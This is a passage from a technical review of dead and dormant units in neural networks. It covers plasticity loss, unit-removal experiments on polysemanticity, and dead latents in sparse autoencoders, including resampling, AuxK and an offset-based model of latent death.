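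Sokar and colleagues traced the buildup of dormant units to changing targets. When they trained a classifier on fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell, but when they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, it jumped at each shuffle. Game-playing agents also have changing targets, because they learn partly from their own estimates of future reward, which change as they learn. Dormant units built up even in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but not when the targets were fixed too.

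In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) explain why changing the labels pushes units' outputs down. Suppose a unit's outgoing weights are 2 to the score for "cat" and −2 to the score for "dog", and the network is confident that an image shows a cat. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the correct one. If the new task also labels the image "cat", both differences are zero, so the gradient for the unit's output is zero too. If the new label is "dog", the differences are 1 and −1, so the gradient for the unit's output is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 4, and training lowers the output.

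The push is therefore zero or downward. Images on which the unit is off can't push it back up, because the ReLU's slope is zero there. If the unit's inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness or the outputs of other ReLUs, lowering its sum on one image never raises it on another. In small networks trained on digits, 82 to 100 percent of live units moved down in the first 200 updates after a change of task.

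On Continual ImageNet, the accuracy of Nakatsuka and Kubo's unmodified network fell from 81.8 percent in the early tasks to 54.9 percent by tasks 451–500 (guessing would give 50 percent). At the end, 90.0 percent of the units in its last hidden layer were dead.

Language models show a milder version of this. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each round, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually became slower to learn, but this happened later in larger models. In the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units were dormant, meaning that each unit's average output was at most 1 percent of the layer's average. The remaining units, fewer than 5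 percent, must have produced at least 99 percent of the layer's total output.

Those units were dormant rather than dead, because they use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that usually passes some gradient even when its output is small. Dormancy also did not track the loss of plasticity. Of the three models the researchers examined most closely, the smallest lost the most plasticity, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth round.

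### Resets and leaky activations

If a dead unit can't recover by itself, the training algorithm can restart it. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, checks for dormant units every 1,000 steps. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that restarting them doesn't disturb the network's output. A restarted unit can still learn. It is now active on some inputs, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient, and once those weights are no longer zero, its incoming weights receive one too.

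ReDo kept agents' scores from collapsing when they made more updates for each step of play. Restarting the same number of units, but choosing them at random or picking the most active ones, made scores collapse. ReDo did not help on four simulated robot tasks, which Sokar and colleagues attribute to networks that were larger than the tasks needed. It helped somewhat on one of these tasks when they made the layers narrower.

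Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, scores each unit by a running average of its output size multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It restarts a few of the lowest-scoring units and protects them from another restart until they have had time to develop. In a layer of 512 units, it restarted about one unit every 200 updates. In the test with 100 classes, the method left almost no dead units and no loss of plasticity.

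Resets could also erase clean detectors for rare things. The running average keeps 99 percent of its old value at each step, so if a unit stays off for 1,000 steps, its score falls to about 0.004 percent of its earlier value. Neither team tested whether resets erase such detectors.

Leaky activations are meant to prevent death rather than reverse it. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero, so some gradient always gets through. In Sokar and colleagues' agents, a slope of 0.01 reduced the number of dormant units only slightly.

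Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found that much steeper slopes work better. When a network learned the classes of CIFAR-100 in sequence, accuracy was highest with slopes of about 0.6 to 0.9. With slopes near zero, about 45 percent of units were inactive, counting very weak units as inactive. Above 0.9, accuracy fell even though few units were inactive. The choice between ReLU and leaky ReLU mattered much less when the network saw all the classes together. Both reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 24 percent for ReLU and 29 percent for leaky ReLU when the classes came in sequence.

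A unit with a slope of 0.8 on its negative side is nearly linear. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, storing more features than dimensions helped only because the ReLU removed negative interference. A leaky activation may therefore change how much units mix features as well as how many units die, which makes it a poor way to test whether dead units cause mixing.

### Cause or symptom

Dead units and loss of plasticity often appear together, but that doesn't show which causes which. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the number of dead units correlated with agents' rewards, but cautions that this does not establish a cause. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) tested several explanations for the loss, including dormant units, and found that none accounted for it in every setting.

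Nakatsuka and Kubo's results on Continual ImageNet show how weak the connection is. The last column compares each network with one trained from scratch on the same late tasks, and a negative number means the older network did better.

| Network | Last hidden layer dead | Points behind a new network |
|---|---|---|
| unmodified, learning rate 0.001 | 90.0% | 28.2 |
| unmodified, learning rate 0.0001 | 48.6% | −4.1 |
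| ReDo | 22.6% | −4.4 |
| continual backpropagation | 1.0% | −3.9 |
| averages subtracted and biases restrained | 0.0% | −7.8 |
| layer normalisation | 40.0% | 17.1 |
| batch normalisation | 0.0% | 11.0 |

With the lower learning rate, nearly half of the units in the last hidden layer died, but the network lost no plasticity. The network with batch normalisation did lose plasticity, even though no unit in that layer was dead. On the task with rearranged digits, limiting the size of the weights prevented the loss of plasticity even though 91.3 percent of the units in the first hidden layer died.

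Nakatsuka and Kubo also tested causation more directly. They took a network from late in the sequence and, for learning only, replaced the slopes of its activation functions with those of the same network early in the sequence. The swap did not immediately change the network's outputs, but its accuracy on the next task rose by 15.7 points, about 55 percent of what it had lost. Giving the late slopes to the early network lowered its accuracy by 21.2 points.

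This is good evidence that missing slopes slow learning. It doesn't show that dead units in particular are responsible, because a unit that is off for most inputs also has a slope of zero on those inputs. The effect also depends on the task, since restoring the early slopes did not help with the next set of rearranged digits.

A network can lose useful units in other ways. A ReLU that is on for every input just outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) finds that the shifts that kill some units can leave others in this linear state. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that ordinary gradient descent also can't separate units that have become exact copies of each other. A layer with many copies therefore has fewer distinct units than live ones. Prakash, He and colleagues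 (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, treat inactive units as part of a broader change in which the loss becomes almost flat in most directions.

Dead units therefore seem to be both a symptom and a cause of learning problems. Changing labels and large offsets kill units, and because dead units get no gradient, learning slows if too few working units are left. The number needed depends on the task and the size of the layer.

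### How the count depends on the rule

The number of live units counted in the same network can vary widely with the rule used. Norton's Pong agents with the average subtracted had 59 to 63 live units under the 1 percent rule, but 38 to 53 under another of Norton's rules, which requires an average output above 0.01. Two invented units in a layer whose average output is 1 show how such rules can disagree.

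| | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| inputs that turn it on | 5% | 0.5% |
| output when on | 0.1 | 10 |
| average output | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| on for at least 1 percent of inputs | alive | dead |
| average output above 0.01 | dead | alive |
| dormant at τ = 0.025 | yes | no |

Neither unit is dead in the strict sense. Terms also differ between papers. Prakash and colleagues use "dormant" for units that are positive on every input, which is nearly the opposite of what Sokar and colleagues mean by it.

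To check whether a count picks out the units that matter, Norton silenced the units counted as live, then those counted as dead, and had the agent play again each time. If the count is right, the agent's score should collapse in the first case and change little in the second. The count passed this check in the first Breakout experiments but failed it in three others, and Norton did not run the check on the Pong agents.

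The count depends on the data as much as on the threshold. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted dormant units on Vietnamese text, which the models had not seen during their main training. A unit that responds only to Chinese characters would be counted as dormant on this text, even if it was useful for Chinese. Some of the 95 percent may be such units.

In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026) show how much the number of inactive units can vary between image classes. They trained networks with 4,096 units in each hidden layer and counted the units in the last hidden layer that were off for every training image of a given class.

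| Dataset | Classes | Units dead for an average class | Units dead for some classes but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 1,058 | 2,446 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 1,207 | 3,230 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 998 | 2,082 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2,278 | 4,095 |

On CIFAR-100, more than half of the layer's units would count as dead on images of one class, but at most one would count as dead across all the images. These class-selective dead units still work but ignore some classes.

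A unit can be inactive for some classes without being clean. The CIFAR-100 figures imply that an average unit was active for about 44 of the 100 classes. Such a unit might detect a property those classes share, or it might respond to a mix of many unrelated properties, and we can't tell which from the count.

### What happens to the surviving units

None of these studies measured whether the surviving units became more mixed. The closest measurement is a layer's rank, roughly the number of independent directions its activity uses. In a layer of 512 units, Sokar and colleagues found an effective rank of 449 without ReDo and 471 with it. Dohare and colleagues found that rank fell as units became inactive. But rotating a layer's axes leaves its rank unchanged, so a clean layer and a thoroughly mixed one can have the same rank.

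Norton's Pong agents would suit a direct test because they played the same game and had the same early layers but ended up with very different numbers of live units. The agents would have to be equally skilled when compared, since a poor player may respond to fewer features for reasons unrelated to dead units.

Studies in other settings have looked at both dead units and units that mix concepts. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) reports that training a sparse autoencoder to have cleaner latents cut its share of dead latents from 23.8 to 3.7 percent, but the researchers changed how clean the latents were, not how many units were live. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) is more relevant to the claim about dead units. After researchers removed units and retrained the model, some of the remaining units responded to both the lost concept and their original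 one.

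## Experiments that take units away

If units become mixed because there are too few of them, removing some should make the rest mixed. Researchers have studied the loss of units in three settings, which differ in how the rest of the network can respond. In the first, they remove units from a trained network and don't train it further, so the other weights stay the same. In the second, they retrain the network after the removal, so the remaining units can take over features that the lost ones carried. In the third, units die during training, and the others can adapt to each loss, but training is also changing them for other reasons.

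### Removal without retraining

Even without retraining, removing a unit can make units in later layers polysemantic. Suppose unit A outputs 1 on HTML tags and on chess openings, unit B outputs 1 only on chess openings, and unit C in the next layer computes ReLU(A − B). C outputs 1 on tags and 0 on chess openings, so it is a clean tag detector. Removing B makes C output 1 on both. C becomes polysemantic because it loses the input that kept it from firing on chess openings, not because the network moved a lost feature onto it.

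Many experiments that remove units, including Morcos and colleagues' tests of class-selective units, measure how much worse the network's answers get but not what the remaining units respond to.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, did examine the features inside damaged networks, though they removed single weights and kept every unit. They pruned three small language models without retraining them, then trained one SAE on each original model's activations and another on the pruned model's. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction in one SAE and a direction in the other were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After they removed the smallest 30 percent of weights from Gemma 3 1B, 76.0 percent of the features in the rarest fifth survived, compared with 14.6 percent in the most common fifth.

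Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to damage common features because they rely on weights that many features share. The way SAEs learn may also explain the result. When the team trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starts, fewer than 4 percent of the features matched. Their comparisons between original and pruned models used one seed as the reference and matched 50 to 80 percent of features at low levels of pruning. If both SAEs in these comparisons started from the same random weights, rare latents might match only because they had received few updates and stayed close to those weights.

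Even a genuine match would not show that single units stayed clean. The directions an SAE finds can span many units, so it may find the same features in a layer regardless of how the individual units have changed.

### Relearning a removed concept

Networks often recover well with more training after losing units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that one episode of retraining restored most of an image classifier's lost accuracy, even after it lost up to 80 percent of the filters in a layer. Recovery doesn't show what the remaining units did, because the network may have used spare units, changed other layers or put several features on one unit.

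In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez studied the units that remain after others are removed. They first trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. To find the units most closely tied to location names, they ranked the units by the difference between each unit's average output on those names and its average output on other words. They removed the top half by setting the units' weights to zero and then retrained the model.

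They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Right after the removal, DistilBERT had a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147, so its F1 was 2 × 0.019 × 0.147 / 0.166 = 0.034. The table shows how it recovered and the results for a second model, DistilGPT2, which also had half of its units removed at random. All scores cover names of every kind.

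| Stage | DistilBERT, location units removed | DistilGPT2, location units removed | DistilGPT2, random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| just after removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After retraining, units in the middle layers ranked higher for location names than they had before. Lo and colleagues concluded that some units had become polysemantic by learning the lost concept alongside their old one. Their main example is unit 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT. The table lists the five tokens that most influenced how much the unit's output varied.

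| Stage | Top tokens for unit 4148 |
|---|---|
| before removal | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| 2 epochs of retraining | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| 8 epochs of retraining | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

By the usual test of reading the top tokens, this unit arguably became cleaner. At the end it responds to both old and new tokens, but its tokens were already varied before the removal, and afterwards four of the five refer to places or their people.

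Other units changed in different ways. Unit 2405 also started with unrelated top tokens, including "investment" and "dog". When the researchers removed the units tied to people's names instead, it kept "exist" among its top tokens and gained "Hoover" and "Spencer". In the location experiment, unit 4983 started with surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Peterson". After two epochs, its list included "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague", and none of the surnames remained in its top five, so it seems to have switched from one concept to another.

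A few examples can't show which of these changes was most common. That would require measuring how mixed each unit was before and after retraining. The researchers calculated two scores for many units, but neither measures mixing. The similarity score compares the average meaning of a unit's top tokens before and after retraining, so a unit that responded to the same five unrelated words both times would score 1. The saliency score ranks units by how strongly they respond to the concept, so removing the top half of the ranking moves the remaining units up even if their responses stay the same.

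The choice of units is another complication. The numbering implies 768 units per layer, which is the width of the vector that DistilBERT passes from one layer to the next. If the units are the coordinates of that vector, features have less reason to line up with them than with units that each have their own activation function. The units could then look mixed whether or not the model was short of them.

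The removal also may not have targeted location names. In DistilGPT2, removing random units did far more damage than removing the units most closely tied to locations. Lo and colleagues' ranking seems likely to have missed many of the units the model relied on. They say they expected the result because random units probably don't capture coherent concepts that the task needs, but removing units the task doesn't need should do less damage.

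No random removal was reported for DistilBERT, so its collapse may reflect the loss of half its units rather than the loss of one concept. Removing the units tied to people's names lowered its overall F1 to 0.037, almost the same score as after removing the location units. In one run of the location experiment, F1 on location names alone fell to 0.049, no worse than the damage to names in general.

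Further training alone could also have changed the units. DistilGPT2 ended with a higher F1 than it started with after both kinds of removal, probably because it had trained on the task for only three epochs. Retraining an intact copy for the same time would have shown how much the top tokens change without removing units.

The researchers wrote in their preprint that the results demonstrate polysemantic capacities, but changed the verb to "suggests" in the published version. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that a network can relearn a task after losing half its units and that some remaining units start responding to the removed concept. It doesn't show that the remaining units as a group became more mixed.

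### Pruned image networks

Image networks are better suited to counting clean units, because Network Dissection can compare every unit with labelled concepts. Frankle and Bau (2019, *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*) used it to find when interpretable units disappear as weights are pruned. They thought pruning might make no difference, make units clearer by removing clutter, or hide concepts by making the network compress them.

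They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs and removed 20 percent of its weights. They reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, trained the network again and repeated the process. Resetting the weights allowed the network to learn different features suited to its smaller size. After eight rounds, 16.8 percent (0.8⁸) of the weights remained.

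At that point, the last group of layers still had as many interpretable units as before, and accuracy had not fallen. With further pruning, both began to decline. After ten rounds of pruning and retraining had removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70 percent of those matched the same concept as before. More than half of the original detectors therefore still detected the same concept.

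This is evidence against the idea that any large loss of parts makes units mixed. However, Frankle and Bau removed connections and kept all 2,048 units in those layers, so the network was never short of units. Network Dissection could also have missed some mixing, because it keeps only the best match for each unit.

The final decline in the number of detectors is also difficult to interpret. Object and scene detectors were the most likely to disappear, and they did so at about the time accuracy fell. The network may have lost those concepts or spread them over several units, and either change would lower the count. Frankle and Bau pointed out that removing whole filters might give a different result. The network might become less interpretable because it had less room, or a larger share of its remaining units might be interpretable if the removed filters had never been necessary.

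In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) compared removing whole filters from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) with removing single weights or input connections. They retrained the pruned networks, typically for 50 epochs, and scored each unit with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS). To calculate it, a program compares new images with ones that strongly or weakly activate the unit, then measures how well the similarities predict whether the new images will activate it.

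The correlation between the share of the network removed and the average MIS was 0.092, so the amount of pruning had almost no linear relationship with this measure of interpretability. This result is more relevant than the one for ResNet-50 because some of these networks lost units. But von Rad and Seuffert report a single correlation for all their networks, and only one of the three methods removes whole filters, so that correlation could mask an effect specific to losing units.

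The score has weaknesses. Pruned networks that had not been retrained could still get high scores, although they were right only about 0.1 percent of the time. This is possible because a unit that responds only to colour is easy to predict even in a useless network. Units in the final layer, which each stand for one class, scored poorly, although their top images should have been easy to recognise. The score may also fail to reveal mixed units. If a unit responds to both dog noses and metal poles, a new picture of either can resemble some of the unit's top images.

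These networks also had spare capacity. One version of GoogLeNet reached an accuracy of almost 72.3 percent when retrained after losing 60 percent of its weights, compared with 72.1 percent for an intact network trained for 50 extra epochs. The claim about dead units predicts mixing only once a layer has too few units, and a network that loses most of its weights without losing accuracy may not have reached that point. The small image-generating networks of Do and colleagues, which became clearer as they lost units that had near-duplicates, may not have reached it either.

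### Latents that die during training

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, studied a network in which many units died during training. They combined a VAE with ten latents and an SAE with 8,192 latents that takes its input from one of the VAE's convolutional layers. For each image, the SAE keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. The researchers lowered k from 500 to 50 over 50 epochs while the whole network kept training.

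This limits how many latents can be active at once without removing any. Different images can use different sets of 50, so all 8,192 latents could in principle have stayed in use. Many died anyway, although the researchers tried to revive them during training. On dSprites, the share of latents active on less than 0.1 percent of images rose from 1.2 to 34.4 percent. On Shapes3D, a set of coloured three-dimensional scenes that vary in six ways, it rose from 4.8 to 62.7 percent. The researchers report that the number of specialised latents also fell, while MIG did not change significantly. They conclude that disentanglement survived even though the interpretability of single units collapsed.

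A simpler explanation for the stable MIG is that Roy and colleagues measured it on the VAE's ten latents, while the latents that died were in the SAE. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the SAE's latents stayed clean. The scores were also low and varied a lot between runs. In a version of the dSprites experiment that used a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed k, the average was 0.226 with a standard deviation of 0.248.

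The figures for specialised latents on dSprites contradict each other. One table gives 1,188 as the final number, when k was 50. Another gives 1,188 as the starting number and 328 as the final one. The second table may contain a copying error, because the final number for Shapes3D is also 328, with the same standard deviation of 42. The results of extra training also suggest that 1,188 is the final number. The researchers report that 100 more epochs reduced the number by 54 percent, which would leave about 546, and their later analysis found 555. If 1,188 is the final number, they give no starting number for dSprites, so we can't tell whether specialised latents became more or less common there.

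The figures for Shapes3D are consistent, so we can check whether the surviving latents became less specialised. The table shows the number of specialised latents divided by the number still alive.

| Shapes3D | Dead | Live latents | Specialised | Share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, k = 500 | 4.8% | 7,799 | 905 | 11.6% |
| end, k = 50 | 62.7% | 3,056 | 328 | 10.7% |
| after 100 more epochs | 59.8% | 3,293 | about 600 | 18% |
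| sparsity penalty instead of k | 90.6% | 770 | 86 | 11.2% |

The number of specialised latents fell by almost two-thirds, but their share of the live latents hardly changed. With the sparsity penalty, only about one latent in ten stayed live, yet about 11 percent of those were still specialised. After extra training at k = 50, the specialised share was higher than at the start. Most of the fall in number therefore came from latents dying, and there is little sign that the remaining ones became less specialised.

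Even a fall in that share would not prove mixing. Roy and colleagues count a latent as specialised if its mutual information with at least one factor is above 0.5. A latent that responds to both shape and colour can pass this test, and a clean latent can fail it if it is on too rarely to carry much information. For example, a perfect detector for one of ten equally common colours is on for 10 percent of images and carries only 0.47 bits about colour.

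Lowering k makes this problem worse if the calculation uses the outputs left after the cut. When 50 of 8,192 latents are active per image, the average latent is active for only 0.6 percent of images. A perfect on/off detector that fires that rarely carries about 0.05 bits, so it would fail even the lowest threshold tested, 0.2. Lowering k could therefore reduce the number of latents counted as specialised without making any latent less clean.

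### Measuring mixing before and after

No published study appears to track how mixed the surviving units become as others die during training. Networks from research on loss of plasticity would suit such a study, because the share of dormant units varies widely among them. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), for example, reports that 50.0 percent of units were dormant at the end of ordinary continual training. The share was 62.3 percent with ReDo and at most 5 percent with most of the other methods tested.

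*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* provides a suitable score for how much a unit mixes features. For each example, the paper lists the unit's weighted inputs instead of adding them up, to show which ones made the unit fire. Two examples that activate a unit for the same reason should have similar lists, so a large average distance between lists suggests that the unit is mixed. Researchers could calculate this distance for every surviving unit before and after the others die.

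Such a score would also use more evidence than five top tokens. In GPT-2 small, the same work found a unit whose examples of one behaviour outnumbered those of another by almost 50 to 1. A list of five tokens would probably miss the rarer behaviour.

*Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits* reports a comparison of this kind in mice, using recordings made near the damaged area before and after a stroke. The share of surviving neurons that responded to the affected whisker fell, then returned to its earlier level over one to two months. It should have risen above that level if survivors had taken over from the neurons that died. In mice that received rehabilitation, neurons that had already responded to the whisker did so more reliably. Brains and artificial networks learn differently, but these results suggest that recovery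 after a loss doesn't have to come from survivors taking on a second role.

The closest experiment in artificial networks is to add units and check whether the existing ones become cleaner. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than features to reconstruct. They found that when a feature without its own latent is correlated with a feature that has one, that latent mixes in part of the feature without one.

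An example with a single latent shows why. Suppose feature 1 appears alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10 percent, and feature 2 never appears alone. The latent uses one direction both to read the input and to rebuild it. If it points exactly along feature 1, it rebuilds feature 1 perfectly but always misses feature 2, so the average squared error is 0.1. If it tilts 17 degrees towards feature 2, it makes a small error when feature 1 is alone but a much smaller error than before when both are present. The average error falls to 0.07, so training favours the mixed latent.

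When the two features were independent, the trained latent represented only feature 1. An SAE with two latents learned both features cleanly when they were correlated but not nested. Mixing therefore required both too few latents and correlated features. A strong enough sparsity penalty prevented mixing for some positively correlated features.

Chanin and colleagues tested this in SAEs trained on real language models. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. As a control for the effects of extra training, they also continued training the original SAE on the same text. They then compared the directions of the old latents in the two versions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the difference between the old latent's two directions should lie partly along the new latent's direction.

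The effect was stronger than for random directions at every SAE size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was much larger in small SAEs. In one case, a single added latent came to respond to links to style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

This is good evidence that a shortage can cause mixing, because relieving the shortage partly reversed the mixing. But an SAE's latents have to rebuild everything in a layer, while the units of an ordinary network can drop features that its task doesn't need. Adding latents is also not the exact reverse of losing them, since a clean latent that loses a neighbour late in training might change less than one that learned under a shortage from the start.

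## Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, old latents became cleaner when an SAE gained new ones. SAEs also lose latents by accident, which leaves fewer to give each feature a latent of its own. If 70 percent of an SAE's 32,000 latents are dead, the remaining 9,600 can represent at most 9,600 features at one feature per latent. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that the remaining latents must then compensate, which could bring back the superposition that the SAE was meant to undo. This argument applies the claim about dead units to latents, and it assumes that the layer has more than 9,600 features worth reconstructing and that the SAE doesn't leave some of them out.

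### Resampling, ghost gradients and auxiliary losses

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. At intervals during training, they looked for dead latents, which had stopped firing, and resampled them by giving them new weights that pointed towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly.

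In 2024, Jermyn and Templeton proposed ghost gradients, which give dead latents a gradient without directly changing their weights. The method reconstructs activations from the dead latents, using the exponential of each latent's input sum where the ReLU would give zero. The exponential is always positive, but it falls from 0.37 for a sum of −1 to 0.00005 for a sum of −10, so a latent whose sum is far below zero still gets almost no help.

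Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, worked with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents for each input. They added an auxiliary loss, called AuxK. First, the SAE rebuilds an input x as x̂ in the usual way, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. The method then rebuilds that error as ê, using only the strongest of the dead latents. Training minimises

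loss = |x − x̂|² + α|e − ê|²

so a dead latent gets a gradient for supplying what the live ones miss. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives typical settings: α is 1/32, the error is rebuilt from 2k latents, and a latent qualifies if it has not fired for a whole epoch.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90 percent of latents died without measures to prevent it. When they used AuxK and initialized each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, only 7 percent were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216.

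AuxK does not always eliminate dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that they persisted on synthetic data when few latents could be active at once. Some of them fired occasionally, but too rarely to be counted as alive, which may mean that training had settled on a poor solution.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a high share of dead latents can still have many live ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and called a latent dead if it stayed off for 10 million tokens.

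| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE had the highest share of dead latents but also the largest number of live ones. Some of its "dead" latents may have been detectors for rare things. A latent that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 61 percent chance of not firing in a random sample of 10 million tokens.

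### Shift and signal

Simon and colleagues found that for many models, most SAE latents are dead before training starts, whereas resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all treat death as a problem that arises during training. They trained SAEs of the same design on different models. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72 percent were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. For the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from under 20 to over 80 percent depending on the layer.

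At the start, the biases are zero and a latent's input sum is w·x, where w is its weights and x is the activation it reads. If μ is the average activation, the sum splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input, while the second part, the signal, varies. An example is the earlier layer whose two inputs average 3 and 4, each with a variance of 0.5, now with three latents.

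| Weights | Shift | Standard deviation of the signal | Inputs that turn it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6, −0.8 | −5 | 0.71 | practically none |
| 0.8, −0.6 | 0 | 0.71 | half |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 5 | 0.71 | practically all |

Only the second latent turns on and off depending on the input. Simon and colleagues call the first one dead by ReLU because its sum never rises above zero.

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead because it is never among the K largest. If the SAE keeps only the largest of these three latents, it keeps the third on practically every input and never keeps the second, although the second's sum is often positive. Simon and colleagues call such a latent "dead by TopK".

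### From the offset to a death rate

Simon and colleagues use the offset, which they call γ, to derive the share of latents that start out dead. The offset is the average activation's distance from zero, divided by the spread.

A new latent's weight vector has a random direction and a length of 1. In d dimensions, the shifts of different latents are approximately normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of |μ|/√d. A typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of |σ|/√d, where |σ| is the spread of the activations. The standard deviation of the shifts is therefore γ = |μ|/|σ| times that of the signal.

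The remaining question is how negative a shift has to be to kill a latent. Among 100,000 values from a normal distribution, we expect one to be more than 4.26 standard deviations above the average. Simon and colleagues call this number C. If a latent's shift is below −C, we expect fewer than one of the 100,000 inputs to turn it on, so they count it as dead. The share of latents with such a shift is

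P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must rank among the top k to be active, not just exceed zero. When γ is large, nearly the same latents rank in the top k on every input, so the threshold for activation hardly changes. The share of latents that never reach this threshold is about Φ(t − C/γ), where t is 2.42 for an SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 latents. This share includes the latents whose sums are always negative.

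| γ | C/γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.001% | approximation unreliable |
| 8 | 0.53 | 30% | 97% |
| 40 | 0.11 | 46% | 99% |

The share of dead latents can't exceed 50 percent with ReLU, because half of all random directions point towards the average activation. With TopK it can reach 99.2 percent, when only the 64 latents with the largest shifts ever fire.

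Dataset size has a small effect on the predicted share of latents that are dead by ReLU. At γ = 8, that share is 32 percent with 10,000 inputs and 28 percent with a million.

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, image, protein and genome models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK (1 would mean the same order). In some protein layers, fewer latents were dead than the formula predicted because extreme signals were more common than in a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signal was typically about 8 standard deviations, enough to turn on latents that would be dead according to the formula.

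They rescaled every activation to the same size before measuring γ, and the result depends on this step. Without it, the correlation in the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, meaning that layers with a higher γ tended to have fewer dead latents. Rescaling makes sense because multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents rank highest, so differences in size between activations shouldn't affect the measure.

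The offset can't explain every kind of dead latent. Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs were trained on the same layer, so they had the same γ, and the ReLU formula doesn't depend on the number of latents. The rise in dead latents from 2 to 65 percent must therefore have another cause, such as too little training for each latent or a sample too small to contain rare features.

### Why recovery is slow

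An SAE normally subtracts a shared bias from every activation before computing the latents. If training moves this bias to the average activation, the shifts disappear and the latents that are dead by ReLU can start firing. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias in tests on synthetic data, those latents stayed dead permanently.

The latents that were dead by TopK recovered within about 200,000 training steps, whether or not the bias was trainable. They recovered because the outputs of the latents that TopK selected gradually fell, so other latents could be selected with smaller outputs. This decline also pushed some live latents below zero, making them dead by ReLU. These new deaths offset about half the recovery at γ = 20 and nearly all of it at γ = 30. AuxK prevented most of the new deaths at moderate values of γ, but it did little for latents that had started below zero because it also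 applies a ReLU to them.

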